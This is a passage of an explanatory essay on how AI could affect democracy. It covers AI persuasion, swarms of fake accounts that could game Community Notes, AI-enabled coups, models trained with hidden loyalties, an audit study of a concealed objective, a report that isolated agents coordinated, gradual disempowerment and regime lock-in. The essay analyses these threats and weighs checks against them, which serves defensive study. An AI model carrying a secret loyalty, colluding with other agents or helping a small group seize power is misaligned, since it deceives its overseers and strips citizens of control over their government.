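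The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The conspiracy study followed people for only two months and tested a different kind of belief, so the two results can't show whether true beliefs last longer than false ones. The fading does suggest that influence depends on repeated contact, which is harder to arrange than one paid conversation with a willing participant and favours whoever already has people's daily attention.

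### Faking a crowd

People also judge a claim by how many others seem to believe it. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that one operator could use AI to fake such agreement. They define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work on several platforms.

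A swarm of accounts run by one operator can pass for many independent witnesses. Suppose a reader thinks the odds that a rumour is true are 1 to 100, and then sees ten accounts repeat it. If she assumes that each account is independent and twice as likely to post the rumour if it is true as if it is false, the ten posts multiply the odds by 1,024, making the rumour about ten times as likely to be true as false. But if one operator runs all ten accounts and would have posted the rumour whether or not it was true, the odds should still be 1 to 100.

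In Becker's experiments, people who stuck to their first guesses kept influencing the others. This suggests another danger, because a swarm can stick to a false claim indefinitely and would then have the influence that people normally give to someone who is confident and right.

There is still little evidence of large effects, and Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional. In the best-measured case they cite, researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016, but 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the material. Schroeder and colleagues respond that the agency was limited by its reliance on human staff, and that AI removes much of this limit. That is plausible, but producing posts with less labor would not by itself reach the other 99 percent of users.

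Parts of the threat already exist. Deepfakes appeared in campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States in 2024. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. Waight and colleagues' retraining experiment suggests this could work. But none of these examples is a full swarm or shows that fake agreement has changed public opinion.

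Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for accounts whose behaviour is too coordinated to be independent. Platforms could do this without ruling on what is true. The people running such accounts can respond by varying when and how the accounts post. The method would also wrongly flag some real campaigners, because they coordinate too. If a tenants' association asks its members to complain about a landlord on the same evening, their accounts may look much like a swarm of fake ones.

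A swarm might corrupt Community Notes. An operator could spend months having half the accounts rate notes like left-wing users and the other half like right-wing users, then have both halves approve the same false note. The algorithm would count this as agreement across the political divide. Nobody has shown that this would work at scale, but the possibility means that the notes' reliability depends partly on how hard it is to create convincing accounts.

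### Who runs the tools, and who has to act

| | Who runs it | Who can switch it off | Who must act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Habermas Machine** | Google DeepMind researchers, in the trials | Whoever runs it | Nobody, unless a government commits itself in advance |
| **Community Notes** | X, with volunteers and outside developers | X | X's algorithm shows approved notes, but the post's author can ignore them |
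| **Persuasive chatbots** | Researchers, campaigns or companies | The operator or the model's supplier | Nobody |
| **AI swarms** | An operator who may be hidden | The operator, or a platform that detects the accounts | Nobody |

Community Notes comes closest to a self-correcting mechanism, since no manager has to approve a note before it appears, even under a post by the company's owner. X publishes the algorithm and the ratings, which let outsiders count the share of notes that came from AI accounts. But X sets the threshold for showing notes, supplies the posts that AI writers work on and could end the programme. Outsiders could notice if X changed any of this, but they could not reverse it.

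Suppliers of persuasive AI may have a similar advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign can use the best model, the company that builds it can decide which positions the model will argue for. More hopefully, they also suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

The Habermas Machine could give a government a clear statement of what citizens want, but the government would still choose the questions and could ignore the answers. A dictator might find it as useful as a complaints line. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, argue that healthy government requires public input to have a real effect on decisions. They also warn that AI can flood institutions with more submissions than their staff can read, even if every submission is honest.

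The benefits ministry could face this problem if AI helped every refused claimant write a good appeal. If its tribunal can hear 2,000 appeals a year and receives 20,000, the backlog grows by 18,000 a year. The tribunal could reduce the backlog by grouping appeals that share a cause and deciding each group with one ruling. AI could help find the groups, but only a law or the ministry itself could make a ruling binding for everyone in a group.

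## Arguments about extreme and lasting concentration of power

No society yet runs largely on AI, so nobody can measure how that would change a society's institutions. Arguments about it rest on premises, only some of which can be tested against history. One argument is that AI could replace the people who now limit what rulers can do by refusing to cooperate. Another is that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need people's work or taxes. A third is that AI could make a regime permanent. All three concern power concentration, in which a few people or organisations gain control over decisions that others can no longer contest. The third also concerns lock-in, a state of affairs that has become very hard to reverse.

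### Rulers who could do without staff

A ruler cannot arrest protesters or run a ministry alone. In August 1991, Communist hardliners detained the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into Moscow. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that today's autocracies are less repressive than they could be because people often refuse to go beyond a certain point. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* quotes Amodei's warning that AI-enabled autocracies "would not have such limits".

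This check does not always work. Iran's security forces reportedly fired on crowds in January 2026. But it still seems to matter more than the threat of a popular uprising. The economist Ludwig von Mises believed that dictators must follow public opinion or be overthrown. Caplan (2007) argues in *Mises’ democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* that Mises seriously overestimated how much the threat of revolution constrains them. But in *Lecture 7*, his notes for a course on public choice, Caplan writes that nearly all dictators must heed other powerful people or risk a coup. If AI replaced soldiers and officials, it would weaken the stronger of these two checks.

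Even a few unreliable people can ruin a secret plan. Suppose an illegal plan needs 100 officials, and each has a 2 percent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the plan has only a 13 percent chance of staying secret. If AI does the work of 90 of them and never leaks, the chance rises to 82 percent, even though each remaining official is still just as likely to expose the plan.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. It describes several ways this could happen. A head of state might give the army AI systems that obey only him. An insider at an AI company might train a model to be secretly loyal to her. If that model helped build its successors, it could make them loyal to her too, and ministries and armies might end up using them. Or a few people might keep the most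 capable models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else had only older ones.

The argument is more convincing for desk work than for the use of force. A model can already read intercepted messages, but until armies own large numbers of autonomous weapons, a coup leader will need at least some soldiers to occupy places such as television stations. But few may be needed, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stood aside.

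A government's opponents would also have AI. The political scientist Molly Roberts told Truex that machines might free a government from relying on people who have their own incentives, but she expects citizens to adapt in a "cat and mouse game". Her colleague Jennifer Pan is unsure that AI will make monitoring cheaper, because the models that help a government read messages also produce many more messages to read.

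A coup leader would also have to trust his AI systems. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's page for *AI-Enabled Coups* objects that the leader could not easily use people to keep these systems in check, which would make it very easy for misaligned AI (AI with goals its users did not intend) to take power for itself. Harari's captured dictator has the same problem once he is in office. This danger gives a sensible plotter a reason to hesitate, but everyone else would still be at risk if he went ahead.

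### AI that refuses orders

Developers could try to build some of the lost resistance into AI systems. Davidson and colleagues want these systems to refuse to help with coups. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes more broadly that AI agents should obey the law even when the people they work for tell them not to.

Some soldiers will refuse an order that others accept, whereas copies of one model mostly behave alike. If the model reliably recognised an illegal order, the whole force would refuse it, which no human army could guarantee. But wording that deceived one copy would probably deceive them all. If a single model did the work of all 100 officials in the example and had a 2 percent chance of exposing the plan, the plan would have a 98 percent chance of staying secret.

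Using several different models would help only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and existing models make many of the same ones. Separating copies of a model may not make them independent either, because METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from one another had coordinated.

A rule against obeying unlawful orders also depends on who makes the law. It could stop a president who told troops to ignore a court, but it would do little in a country where the ruler writes the laws and appoints the judges. Whoever controls the model's training can also remove the rule. Replacing an army's officers takes years and gives them time to object, but a ministry could switch to a more obedient model overnight. The rule is therefore most useful when the person giving orders does not control the model.

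Hidden loyalties are harder to guard against, since a model might refuse ordinary plotters and still obey the one who trained it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a concealed aim, which is similar to a hidden loyalty, and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, without access to its internals or training data, failed. A real plotter would presumably hide a loyalty more carefully, so the result is mainly evidence that auditors need such access.

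### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Most people could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and because none of them can run without human work. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of national output for over a century. If AI did most of this work, people would lose their main source of income and the influence they have because these systems need their work.

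A government funded by its citizens' taxes benefits when they are educated and productive. One that recruits its soldiers and police from the population can't antagonise their families too much. Kulveit and colleagues think such needs gave governments reason to build schools and extend political rights. A state that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would have less reason to do either. Elections might continue, but politicians could come to depend on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

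Competition could produce this outcome even if nobody wants it. A company that requires human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human officials and officers may fall behind its rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which already draw much of their income from oil or similar sources rather than their citizens' work, and whose governments can become less responsive as a result. The evidence for this effect is disputed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over the oil industry's profits from foreign companies.

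If Andersen and Ross are right, the harm depends on who receives the money first. A government that owned the AI companies could spend their profits without asking anyone. If citizens held the shares and the government had to tax them, it would still depend somewhat on their cooperation. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that existing institutions matter too.

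Retired people are a harder case for the theory. They do little paid work and rarely serve in armies, yet democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Votes can evidently protect people whose work nobody needs. But most other voters expect to grow old, and working people still run the government that pays the pensions. We don't know whether votes would be enough if nearly everyone were in a pensioner's position. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the effect of being needed is hard to recognise because it has never been absent.

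Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, as a remedy, would shift the burden onto the state. Citizens would depend on the state for money, while it would no longer depend on them. The housing-benefit ministry would then be paying the whole electorate, and a faulty program could cut off the income of the same voters who were supposed to vote the minister out.

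The theory also assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques this and a similar scenario, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while AI still needed many people to direct and repair it, those people would keep much of their bargaining power.

To tell whether the process has begun, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount AI systems spend without supervision and the complexity of legislation. Legislative complexity is a poor measure by itself, because lawmakers wrote statutes that were hard to understand long before AI. A better test might be whether citizens can still get a policy reversed when officials and large companies both want to keep it.

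Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They propose limits on what AI may decide or own, but expect these to work mainly as stopgaps. The more money a limit costs a company, the more the company gains by getting around it.

### Whether a regime could become permanent

The worst totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were fairly short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China's rulers allowed a more normal life after Mao's death. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) considers whether a future regime could avoid this pattern.

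In excerpts from the chapter that Econlib (2005) published in advance, Caplan argues that a totalitarian state can last if it solves the problem of succession, which means keeping each generation of leaders committed. But as long as freer countries exist, the state has to expose its future leaders to them or fall dangerously behind, and this contact weakens the leaders' commitment. He therefore considers any technology that helps solve the succession problem a great danger, along with any political movement towards world government.

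It is less clear why successors soften. A reader quoted in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* asked Caplan this question and suggested that envy of Western prosperity was part of the answer. Self-interest may be another part, since in Egorov and Sonin's model a ruler who spares defeated rivals can hope to be spared in turn. When Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, they let him retire.

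A lasting regime might be less brutal than Stalin's. *The totalitarian threat* argues that totalitarian regimes needed only a small fraction of their brutality to retain power, and that most of it served to turn ordinary people into willing servants of the state. A ruler who wanted only to stay in office could leave most people alone, which would also give them less reason to resist.

AI might let a regime preserve its founders' intentions without relying on human successors. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) explains how this could work with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work people can. A constitution or a holy book can't reliably preserve its author's intentions, because later leaders reinterpret it. AI systems that understood those intentions could apply them to new cases. Engineers could store many copies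 of these systems in different places, compare them regularly and replace any that had changed. If the regime doubted the current system's loyalty, it could restart an original copy and ask it to judge.

Copying protects well against random damage. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted in a year, independently of the others, and corrupted copies all agree. If a regime keeps five copies and each year resets them all to the majority version, the majority will be corrupted in only about one year in 100,000. But this process would also preserve any flaw that every copy had from the start, so the first generation of AI would have to adopt the founder's goals correctly, and nobody knows how to guarantee that.

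A regime that preserves its goals can still lose power through invasion, revolt or economic collapse, and even a small yearly risk becomes large over time. The table's figures are based on a risk that stays the same every year.

| Chance of falling in any one year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 0.6% | Practically none |
| **1%** | 37% | 0.004% |
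| **0.1%** | 90% | 37% |
| **0.01%** | 99% | 90% |

AI that reduced a dictatorship's yearly risk of losing power from 5 percent to 1 percent would probably extend its rule from decades to about a century. That would be terrible for the people living under it, but not permanent. To last a thousand years, a regime would have to remove nearly every threat at once, including foreign ones. Finnveden and colleagues recognise this, and their claim that an institution could last for millions of years assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and give it the means to defend itself.

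### When better information helps a regime survive

Correcting errors is usually good, and it might have saved millions of people during the Great Leap Forward. But a regime that notices famines, corrupt officials and disloyal generals early is also harder to bring down. In the invented example based on Egorov and Sonin's model, replacing a mediocre adviser with an accurate program would raise a ruler's chance of surviving twenty periods from 21 to 54 percent.

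Popper wanted citizens to be able to correct the choice of ruler. Correction means almost the opposite in the system that Finnveden and colleagues describe, where machines correct any departure from the ruler's original goals, which would include the formation of an opposition party.

But it might struggle to separate facts from goals. If the founder believed that collective farms grow more food, his successors would have to decide whether this was a goal to preserve or a mistake to fix. Censorship creates a similar problem for the machines. Pan told Truex that she once asked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, about tickets and opening times for a section of the Great Wall. The chatbot deleted the whole conversation when it reached a mention of Mao. A government could give its own officials an uncensored version, but they would then see the information it hides from everyone else. Similar exposure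 led Caplan's successors to lose their commitment.

### Slow adoption and rivalry

All these scenarios may be much further off than progress in AI suggests. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and the much slower spread of those products through society. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and they expect people to keep control of it in the meantime.

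The slow adoption of AI is a good argument against predictions that it will soon run everything, but a weaker one against the fear of coups, because a plotter needs AI in only a few important places. Security services may also adopt AI faster than hospitals, since a ruler can tolerate errors that a hospital can't. *AI-tocracy* found that Chinese police bought more facial-recognition software in the quarter after local unrest. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if adoption were slow. People would have longer to respond, but they would still need an effective response.

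Rivalry between states makes a permanent regime less likely, because rivals can invade it, shelter its exiles or show its future leaders a better way to live. In his 2008 chapter, Caplan guessed at a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 percent if only one country remained. He acknowledged that the figures are guesswork, but they show how heavily his argument depends on whether other states exist.

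The same rivalry makes it harder for any country to keep people in charge, because a government that fears its neighbour's automated army has a strong reason to automate its own. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want international coordination, while Caplan fears that closer political union could lead to a world government. An agreement between independent states about how they use AI might satisfy both, provided it created no central authority able to command them.

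Competition between companies can prevent any one of them from having the only powerful model, and this would make it harder for a company's leaders to stage a coup. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against restricting advanced AI to a few trusted developers, partly because this would concentrate power. But competition offers little protection against a government that can give orders to all the companies, and it can tempt each company to spend less time checking its models for hidden loyalties.

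### What outsiders can compel from AI developers

Outside checks on developers matter to all these arguments because a secret loyalty or an unsafe goal could spread from one developer's model to many institutions. Several new checks appeared in 2026.

In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to accepting them, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could get the deep access that the successful teams had in the hidden-objective experiment. But unless a contract or law prevents it, the company that invites them can also limit what they see or ask them to leave.

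Illinois law requires some developers to undergo an outside audit, but this duty does not in itself oblige them to fix what the auditor finds.

The White House accord of September 29 covers more companies but has less force, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. President Trump signed it with the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

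| | What the developer accepts | What outsiders can compel |
|---|---|---|
| **Embedded evaluators** | Independent evaluators working inside the company | Nothing, unless a contract or law gives them rights |
| **Illinois's audit law** | An outside audit | The audit itself |
| **White House accord** | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Nothing through the courts |

American accident investigators can't compel repairs either, but they can establish what went wrong and publish it even if the regulator objects. An evaluator who needed the company's permission to publish would be much weaker. The right to publish may matter more than the right to enter the building, since a warning that stays inside the company can be ignored, as the legal advice on Robodebt was.

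Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that neither democratic nor authoritarian states can hold autonomous AI to account through law. That seems too strong as long as identifiable companies train the models and own the computers they run on, because a court can fine those companies or order them to switch a system off.

The larger gap in these checks concerns governments. Davidson and colleagues warn about heads of state as well as company leaders. An overseer appointed by the president might catch a company planning to seize power, but could hardly be relied on to stop the president. Stopping a president would take people the president can't dismiss, such as judges, legislators or state officials, with enough access to find out whom the government's AI systems obey and the authority to have them shut down.
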